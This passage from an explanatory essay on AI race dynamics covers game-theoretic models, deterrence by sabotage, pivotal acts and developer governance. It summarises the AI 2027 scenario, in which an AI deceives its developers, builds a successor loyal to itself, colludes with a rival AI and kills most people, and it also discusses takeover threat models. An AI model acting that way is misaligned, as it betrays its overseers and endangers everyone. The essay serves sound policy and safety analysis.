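They give a hypothetical example of how a government might weigh such risks. The United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it, leaving a 10% chance of disaster. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. The American government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead because the 10% risk is smaller.

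Holding back could still be safer for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, American restraint would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2%. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice even for an American government that cared only about the United States.

### Which game are they playing?

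People who consider a race inevitable often describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

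| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | China 10, US 10 | China 2, US 0 |
| **United States races** | China 0, US 2 | China 1, US 1 |

If the United States expects China to hold back, it gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If it expects China to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So there are two stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each country expects. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is better for the United States when

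10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. With these payoffs, an agreement could survive a great deal of distrust, and inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But the low threshold depends on how good mutual restraint is. If restraint were worth 3 rather than 10, each country would need to be at least 50% confident in the other.

This game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if each country prefers winning alone to mutual restraint. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and both would end up with 1 instead of 10. Fear of losing doesn't have this effect, however strong it is. If holding back while the other raced were worth −100 instead of 0, the game would still be a trust dilemma. But to hold back, each country would need to be about 93% sure that the other would too, and needing that much confidence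 could easily ruin an agreement in practice.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) works out when a country would want to win alone. Suppose winning with an obedient superintelligence is worth *W*, a disaster costs *D*, and the winner loses control with probability *q*. If mutual restraint is worth 0, racing against a rival that holds back is worth

(1 − q)W − qD

This is positive only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, so anyone who thinks the risk is higher should prefer mutual restraint. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. The post points out that Elon Musk, like Amodei, has put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. But a commenter notes that the people making the decision may value winning much more than their citizens do. A leader who hoped that superintelligence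 would save him from dying of old age might accept a risk that most people would refuse.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

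That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a country never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races, so a government with even a slight doubt about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more convincingly that one country's choice affects the other's. If China would hold back with a probability of 80% when the United States did, but only 40% when the United States raced, restraint would be worth 2.4 to the United States on average and racing 1.8. The two authors also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would make restraint better than racing when the rival holds back.

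*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, instead assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each country can only choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The country that comes second also benefits, but presumably less.

This can leave both countries worse off. Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 40. If each has an even chance of coming first, each expects 70. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance to 70% and its expected value to 82, before counting the extra risk. If that risk lowers the expected value by 5, speeding up is still worthwhile. But if both countries speed up, their chances are even again and each expects 65, which is less than if neither had. If the extra risk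 lowered the expected value by more than 12, neither would want to speed up.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion. Countries tend to speed up when they think the benefit of coming first exceeds the added risk. When they think the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is partly about which choices countries have. If somebody is bound to build AGI, countries can agree only on how quickly and carefully to do it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, to its model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

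### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly because he doubts a treaty would hold. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently, so the temptation to break any agreement and start an intelligence explosion would be too great. He adds that climate treaties haven't gone well, even though they should be much easier.

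Hunter Ash, who also supports racing, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons makes agreement look easier than it is. A country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and the threat of retaliation deters attacks. But if building superintelligence amounts to using it, a country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with after its rival cheated.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes safety possible, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on alignment and still come first, while a country that is a month ahead can't. The country with the longer lead could also press others to accept safety rules. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei put more weight on what a lead would bring. As Katzke and Futerman quote him, he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped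 for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but give other arguments for it. Obedient AI could cure diseases and make people richer, and people who are ill now would benefit from having it sooner. Progress on alignment may also depend on progress in AI generally, because researchers need advanced systems to study and, if Karnofsky's hope is right, to do much of the research. In that case, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research.

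The argument about leads fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues well. In that model, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, the gap between the leader and its rival divided by the enmity between them, so doubling the gap doubles the safety. But racing helps only if it widens the gap. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, the gap stays the same, while the enmity may grow. For example, with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. If the race raises enmity to 1, the leader has to double its gap to stay as safe as before.

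Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation will be the best available for half as long. Researchers therefore get less done on safety at every level of capability, even if better AI helps them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many safety tests are useful only if developers can stop when a test goes badly, which a race discourages. And some precautions, such as passing laws or negotiating with China, take time however good the AI is.

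Rendall and colleagues answer Aschenbrenner directly. They doubt that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a war, or that it could then force China to accept its rules without intolerable losses. They also doubt that it would use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has spoken of dominating AI but shown little concern about alignment. Another administration might behave differently, but a country can't choose who will be in office when the lead becomes important.

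They also give reasons to think a preventive attack is unlikely. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over something that looked harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to slow down at that point and use its lead for safety, which would extend the period in which its rival had most reason to strike.

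They also doubt that China is racing. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that Americans have created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to build superintelligence. The American government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China. This is useful evidence about public behaviour, but it can't rule out a secret project or a later change of policy. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, though, an American race could lead China to start racing too.

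Rendall and colleagues also worry that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. This gives a careful developer a reason to get there first only if it can hurry without becoming careless and if being first would let it stop the others.

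Competitors would still have one reason to help each other, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share alignment methods in the same way, even without a treaty. But some of these methods might also make a rival's AI more useful, which would make a government in a race reluctant to share them.

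### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that countries prevent a race by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They call the resulting stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They argue that no country would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect this response.

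MAIM depends on the fear that a country falling behind may attack, which Katzke and Futerman consider a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make that fear explicit and predictable, so that it deters countries from starting to race. MAIM has an advantage over a treaty because a country doesn't have to trust its rival, only to believe that the rival can see what it's doing and respond.

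Both conditions are hard to meet. If a country noticed 80% of secret projects and could stop half of those it noticed, 60% would still succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries with strong cyber forces have seldom done severe, well-targeted damage with cyberattacks, even in wartime. Important AI projects will also become better protected, partly with the help of AI. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, countries would have only missiles left. A country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there.

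MAIM also works only if governments already take its threat seriously. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't expect anybody to start a war over it, and may approve a project that rivals consider a mortal threat. The red line is also hard to draw because, unlike a missile launch, AI progress is gradual, and nobody knows which system would be the dangerous one.

Even if MAIM worked, its effect would probably be temporary. Bombs can destroy big clusters of chips, but they can't undo improvements in algorithms, which may eventually let researchers reach the same level with much less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore see deterrence mainly as a way to gain time for research and negotiation. They also warn that countries in such a stand-off might train their best AI systems to outwit and overpower human opponents, which could make those systems harder to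 control.

No one can say whether MAIM or a race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. A different RAND proposal depends less on what a rival does. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States strengthen its AI industry against shocks and prepare to counter new AI-based weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If that worked, the United States would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to take risks to come first.

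### What people do in race games

People often behave differently from the rational players in game theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people in a simple race. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

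Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum, or 30% in the group with a 60% maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that each person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

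The researchers then looked for other patterns, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. Their main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe move in reply. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

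The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result was only just statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules made this likely because an Unsafe move took a player further, so it is weak evidence that races reward less careful competitors.

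The habit of copying a rival's last move fits a trust dilemma, where the best choice depends on what each side expects the other to do. It also somewhat supports the idea that one country's restraint could encourage another's. But in the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a disaster in a race to superintelligence could also kill people who had been careful. A player might be more cautious with everyone's lives at stake, or less cautious because most of the harm would fall on other people.

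Simulation games are more realistic in some ways, because players take the roles of governments or companies and can negotiate, bluff and attack. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran such games for *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). According to Katzke and Futerman, countries in second place in these games regularly ended up in direct military conflict. If no treaty protected their independence after a rival deployed its AI, they could see that deployment as a threat to their existence. This makes the danger of preventive war more plausible, but it doesn't show how often real governments would attack, because the designers decide how powerful the AI is and the players don't face the dangers of a real airstrike.

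RAND runs exercises with a narrower aim. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis caused by advanced AI while they work out what it means for the United States. Such exercises can reveal options and problems that nobody had thought of, but they can't provide reliable odds because each follows one scenario with a small group of people.

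Companies and states differ from players in a laboratory in ways that could make them either safer or more reckless. A company has investors who want it to win, but also lawyers, regulators and employees who may object. A government has time to consult experts, though perhaps not during an intelligence explosion. Players in the experiment could also respond to exactly what their rival had done, while a real developer sees its rivals' new products but very little of their safety testing. If developers match their rivals' caution as the players did, they will have to guess how cautious those rivals are, and a false rumour that a competitor has stopped testing could make them less cautious, just as a true report could.

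## What could a developer with a lead do with it?

Suppose a careful developer gets ahead in spite of these pressures. It is close to having AI that does most important intellectual work better than people, but it isn't sure the AI is safe. Using the AI quickly may cause the catastrophe it fears, but if it waits, someone less careful may build and use a similar system. Karnofsky calls this the *deployment problem*. He compares it to racing through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

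AI companies have begun to describe their position in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that their executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

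### How long to wait

A made-up example shows the tradeoff between deploying early and waiting. It assumes that only the first system deployed can cause a disaster. A developer's system has a 20% chance of causing one if the developer deploys it today, and each month of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. But each month there is also a 3% chance that a careless rival deploys a system with a 50% risk of disaster.

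| Months the developer waits | Risk from its own system by then | Chance that the rival goes first | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 14% | 11% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 31% | 16% |

The best wait here is five months. If the rival had a 10% chance of deploying each month, the best wait would be one month, and waiting that long would reduce the overall risk only to 18.5%.

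The developer also has to judge its own system correctly. If it believed the initial risk was 5% when it was really 20%, it would deploy at once, because waiting a month would seem to raise the overall risk slightly. Karnofsky expects developers to underestimate the risk, since it's easy for them to believe that their own systems are safer than everyone else's.

### What Karnofsky would do with the time

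Karnofsky divides developers into cautious and incautious ones. He hopes the cautious developers together will always be strong enough to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious developers gave up, the incautious ones would soon have the stronger systems.

A cautious developer could use its lead to work on safety. It could build limited systems without ambitious aims, have AI systems check one another, and look for ways to identify an AI's aims from its inner workings. Karnofsky warns that this may take much more effort than making a product safe enough to sell. A company can train away the bad behaviour that customers would notice, but doing so may teach the AI to hide the rest.

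The developer could also test for danger, for instance by training a weak AI to behave dangerously, and share the results. Strong evidence of danger might persuade other developers to slow down. Evidence that the danger was small would be useful too, because careful developers could then move faster.

Deciding what to share is harder. Karnofsky would spread safety techniques widely, but he would be more selective about demonstrations of what the best AI can do, since an impressive one could make rivals race harder. He would keep the model's weights secret, because anyone who stole them would have the AI itself. Some research makes AI both safer and more capable, so a developer will sometimes have to guess whether publishing it would do more good than harm.

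Once a system is safe enough, Karnofsky wants its developer to deploy it for defence without delay. It could find and repair security holes, do alignment research, and help watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos was a modest example of defensive deployment. Karnofsky imagines monitoring beginning with companies promising not to build systems that fail agreed tests, and governments later turning those promises into laws and treaties. In an emergency, governments might use sanctions, cyberattacks or even force against a project that refused to stop.

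Few of these measures make money, and shareholders could sue an ordinary company for holding back a profitable product. Karnofsky would find the situation nerve-racking even if safety took only 10% more effort, because so many developers could decide not to make that effort.

### Four larger plans

These measures help a developer through the next few months or years, but they don't settle what happens when others catch up. Four plans that are more ambitious are meant to settle that.

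| Plan | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all rivals by one decisive act | Obedient AI that can disable every rival project | Some rivals survive or retaliate, or the winner abuses its power |
| Win, then offer rivals a settlement | A lead that rivals can see and can't overturn | Rivals attack before the offer, or the winner breaks its word |
| Hand decisions to an AI trusted to act well | Value alignment, and a reliable way to check it | A mistake that nobody noticed becomes permanent |
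| Hold back and keep options open | Rivals who are far behind or have agreed to wait | The lead runs out, or someone cheats |

Yudkowsky calls the decisive act a *pivotal act*. The usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt the chips other developers would need. The plan appeals to people who think alignment is very hard, because the AI only has to carry out one assigned task, and nobody has to work out beforehand what a good future would be.

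The researcher Seth Herd doubts that early AGI could do anything so neat. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he argues that if progress is fairly slow, the AI would have to sabotage existing projects by hacking them and then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. The sabotage might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try it. The need for monitoring is a serious weakness in the plan, because researchers whose chips had melted would still know how to build AI. Somebody would have to keep policing them for as long as that knowledge survived, which would turn the single act into something close to a world government.

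Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer to leave China and other rivals alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted safety rules and limits on who could build it. Rivals who knew they had lost would have good reason to accept. But they would have the strongest reason to attack just before their defeat became clear, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in their account of deterrence by sabotage. The losers would also have very little left to bargain with by the time they received the offer, so their safety would depend on the winner's goodwill.

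Herd hopes for a plan that ends with an AI in charge. The first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would be alarmed enough to declare a worldwide halt to further AGI development. They would offer to share the benefits, and would order their AGI to enforce the halt with as little force as possible and to work on value alignment. They would then launch a superintelligence that acted on its own good values, before a ruthless person could take control of the obedient AGI. This would remove the danger of a bad human ruler, but people would have no way to correct the superintelligence if they had misjudged its values.

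Some decisions also can't wait for a trustworthy superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that power-hungry people could use weaker AI to seize a country or an AI company. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody could ask it to restore the balance of power.

A leader that held back would try to leave the big decisions open until people had thought much harder about them. Some philosophers call this a *long reflection*. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes what this might involve. The leading country could decline to pool its companies' chips, even though pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the biggest training runs. It could keep people involved in AI research even when this slowed the work. Countries could agree not to settle space yet and give important new laws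 an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that created the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements, which helped persuade the more hesitant ones to join.

MacAskill thinks governments might want to slow down for selfish reasons. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power, and powerful people seldom want to risk a new world order. But slowing down works only while the leader still has a lead to give up or its rivals slow down too.

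The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how the United States and China might slow down together. In its scenario, the two countries make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise that decade as a cautious one, spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. The project recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen.

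Readers disagreed about whether the delay would last. One thought researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspectors watching big data centres would miss. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small laboratory would be unlikely to find such a method. If the second reader is wrong, limits on chips can't secure a long reflection, and governments would have to restrict the research itself.

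### One vote, two endings

The best-known story about using a lead is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. Some staff have found inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

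In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 proves so useful that politicians and generals come to rely on it. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. After an arms race, the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace treaty and a joint successor that is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AIs. People enjoy a few years of great wealth before the joint successor kills nearly all of them in 2030.

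In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead.

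The government gets the lead back by closing the next five American AGI projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, takes control. Its AI suggests a deal with China as one option, but the President decides to try to win outright. China's misaligned AI secretly betrays its government in exchange for resources in space. Most people end up safe and rich under a world government that the United States controls, and a very small group decides what the AI does.

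The vote decides whether AI takes over or a committee rules, and people in general aren't in control in either ending. In the second ending, the developer uses up its lead by being careful, and the government restores the lead through a merger that concentrates power. Such a merger can make people more likely to keep control of AI but less likely to share that control.

The committee never becomes a dictatorship. Some members think about seizing power but worry that their allies or the AI might betray them. Once researchers can read an AI's reasoning well enough to find its own hidden aims, they can also find a hidden loyalty to a person. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly plot with its help. Members of the scenario's team have put the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, if AI doesn't take over, at between 2% and 20%.

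Besides a different vote, the happier ending needs a company that can shut its AI down, an alignment method that works within a few months, and spare computing power that the government can hand over. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes two of the original assumptions. It doesn't assume that OpenBrain could switch Agent-4 off, and it gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. Slowing down for even two months would then put the company in third place.

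The original scenario also assumes an extremely fast intelligence explosion, from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment, found that the measurable trends were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a company would reach the "automated coder" in mid-2027. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's own median estimate for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

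The authors admit that some of their predictions were wrong. In the story, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power an overriding priority, but it doesn't seem to have done either. The companies' security is also probably worse than the authors predicted. They now say that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later without proving the forecasts wrong. The authors are assessing their own work, and so far they can mostly assess only the speed of progress. The finding that AI research is moving at three-quarters of the predicted pace is very little evidence of whether a real committee would face such a clear choice, or whether either ending would follow from it.

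### Obedient AI in too many hands

Giving everybody powerful AI to avoid rule by a small committee could be dangerous too. In his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one could be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The easily made biological weapons that worry Karnofsky might be one, because somebody would use them. Obedient AI that could do any kind of research would let each of its owners invent many more technologies, which would make drawing a black ball more likely.

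Herd applies a similar worry to AI itself. In this scenario, developers solve intent alignment, nobody performs a pivotal act, and more and more people acquire AGI that can improve itself. Any one of them could order an AI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and attack when it was ready. Each owner would know that the others could do the same, and that whoever moved first would probably win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. The most ruthless player would have an advantage because they would use methods the others wouldn't.

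The chance of such an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering one, the chance of at least one attack in fifty years is 36% with nine owners, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, and over 99% with a hundred. Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligence could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found better ways to cooperate.

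Wide access could also help people who want to threaten an attack without carrying it out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that new weapons would make blackmail easier, which favours reckless groups. A government that cares about its citizens can't convincingly threaten to release a plague that would kill them too, but a small fanatical group might be able to.

A common reply is that defenders would have AI too. If millions of systems were repairing security holes and looking for hidden factories, an attacker with similar AI would have a much harder time. Herd answers that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one. Both could be right about different weapons. Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, argues that a pivotal act becomes necessary only if future war favours the attacker or the side with the smarter AI, and if the decisive weapons are also cheap or easy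 to develop secretly. Tyre and Herd expect these conditions to hold. But a hidden project would need chips, power and materials, and it would have to outgrow rivals who had more of all three and were also improving their AI. Herd's argument is therefore much stronger for software or biological weapons than for secret robot armies.

People can also use powerful AI without owning it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests for help with weapons and cut off users who make them, but it can't do either once it publishes the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends giving many people access to superintelligent advice while withholding particular dangerous knowledge. If only a few leaders had such advice, everyone else would find it very hard to hold them to account. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* would have several companies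 in several countries advance slowly, and Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

This compromise protects the world from reckless users, but the companies that run the models could still misuse them. It probably works best with a few companies that can watch one another and many users who would notice if a company began to favour itself.

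Fear of too many groups controlling AGI can lead back to only one controlling it. After discussing his argument with readers, Herd concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before others caught up, even if it was risky, because the danger of waiting was so obvious. They would sincerely believe they were preventing a disaster, much like Dr Reeves in Forethought's story.

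### Deals before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. This would make winning less important. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that both sides could gain, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything. The same reasoning applies to the side that is ahead. MacAskill writes that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

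The argument depends on the first slices being worth more than the last. Say a country values a share *x* of the world's resources at √x. A guaranteed share is then as good as a chance *p* of getting everything when

√x = p, or x = p²

A country with an 80% chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 64%, and one with a 20% chance should accept anything above 4%. That leaves 32% of everything for them to bargain over. The table shows what happens if China is more optimistic.

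| America's estimate of its own chance | China's estimate of its own chance | Smallest shares they would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 64% and 4% | 32% |
| 80% | 50% | 64% and 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 70% | 64% and 49% | Nothing |

Overconfidence can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both countries. So can a ruler who values dominance itself and sees 80% of the world as a poor substitute for all of it. But the square root assumes only a modest dislike of risk, and American guidelines for weighing the costs and benefits of policies assume a considerably stronger one. And if there is a 10% chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone, the two countries' chances of winning fall to 72% and 18%, so both could gain from a deal even if neither minds risk.

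Such a deal is harder to keep than to make. Once the United States had superintelligence, it would give up 20% of everything by sharing and gain little it couldn't take for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the winner would lose its incentive to share, so they want both sides to bind themselves in advance. A promise of money would be especially weak because the winner could stop paying, so the losing side would be safer with something it could hold and defend.

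Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of chip production. MacAskill expects this to give them considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because chip factories take a long time to build. Their power would fade as the leader built its own factories.

The treaty in *AI 2027* uses a more ambitious method. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only an AI designed to uphold the agreement, and they do so in step so that neither gains by pulling out halfway. Once most chips on both sides had been replaced, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to overcome the AI running on its own chips. This might work, but both countries would have to be sure of the new AI's goals. In the ending where people die, the same kind of replacement installs an AI that is loyal to neither country.

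Someone might also cheat before anyone has won. In its plan for a slowdown, the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. Suppose China has accepted a guaranteed 20%, which is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, on the scale above, and that a secret project would have a 10% chance of winning everything. If the project fails unnoticed, China keeps its 20%. If inspectors find it, the race resumes and China has a 20% chance of winning, which is worth only 0.2. China does better by cheating if inspectors never find failed projects, but worse if they find a quarter of them or more.

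A reader of the plan objected that a secret project would benefit China even if it didn't win, because the agreement would slow America down in the meantime. In the example, if cheating raised China's chance of winning a resumed race from 20% to 40%, it would be worth about 0.46, slightly more than honesty, even if inspectors found every project that failed. To deter cheating, the countries would have to make sure that a country caught cheating ended up worse off than before the deal, for instance by letting the other side keep enough computing power in reserve to regain its lead.

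Similar deals are possible within a country, which is why Forethought wants powerful people to agree now to safeguards against coups. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all Americans might accept these safeguards today, but few politicians take superintelligence seriously enough to see a reason to adopt them.

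## What binds the companies and governments likely to be first?

Every plan for using a lead, from a short pause to a treaty, depends on a developer keeping its word when doing so is against its interests. The companies and governments most likely to build powerful AI first have said a lot about their intentions. In 2026 they had to act on some of those statements, which gives a little evidence about how far to trust the rest.

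### What they have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise could apply soon, because OpenAI hopes to have a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and its nearest rivals are probably not far behind. But OpenAI decides which rivals have good values and when they are close, and it still competes with all of them.

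Other leaders talk more about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. The plan's opening lines, which Chiang reproduces on his website, describe unchallenged American leadership in technology as "a national security imperative". According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the plan removes regulations and takes account of each state's approach to AI when distributing money, but it also prioritizes research on testing AI systems and understanding how they work.

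In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but in 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. It is not clear from these statements, or from the American ones, what either government would do with a decisive lead.

### Who can overrule the chief executive?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This makes it safer for the directors to hold back a profitable model, but it doesn't oblige them to, because only shareholders can sue directors who neglect the purpose.

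Since a reorganisation in 2025, a nonprofit foundation has appointed OpenAI's board, and a safety committee has had the power to stop a release. Under an earlier version of this arrangement, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't keep the company running without the people who supported him. If AI did the staff's work, neither a board nor a chief executive who defied it would have to fear a walkout.

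Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose most of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The company is now preparing to sell shares to the public, so those shareholders will soon include many new people. At Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders hold most of the votes, so outside shareholders can't overrule them if the founders vote together.

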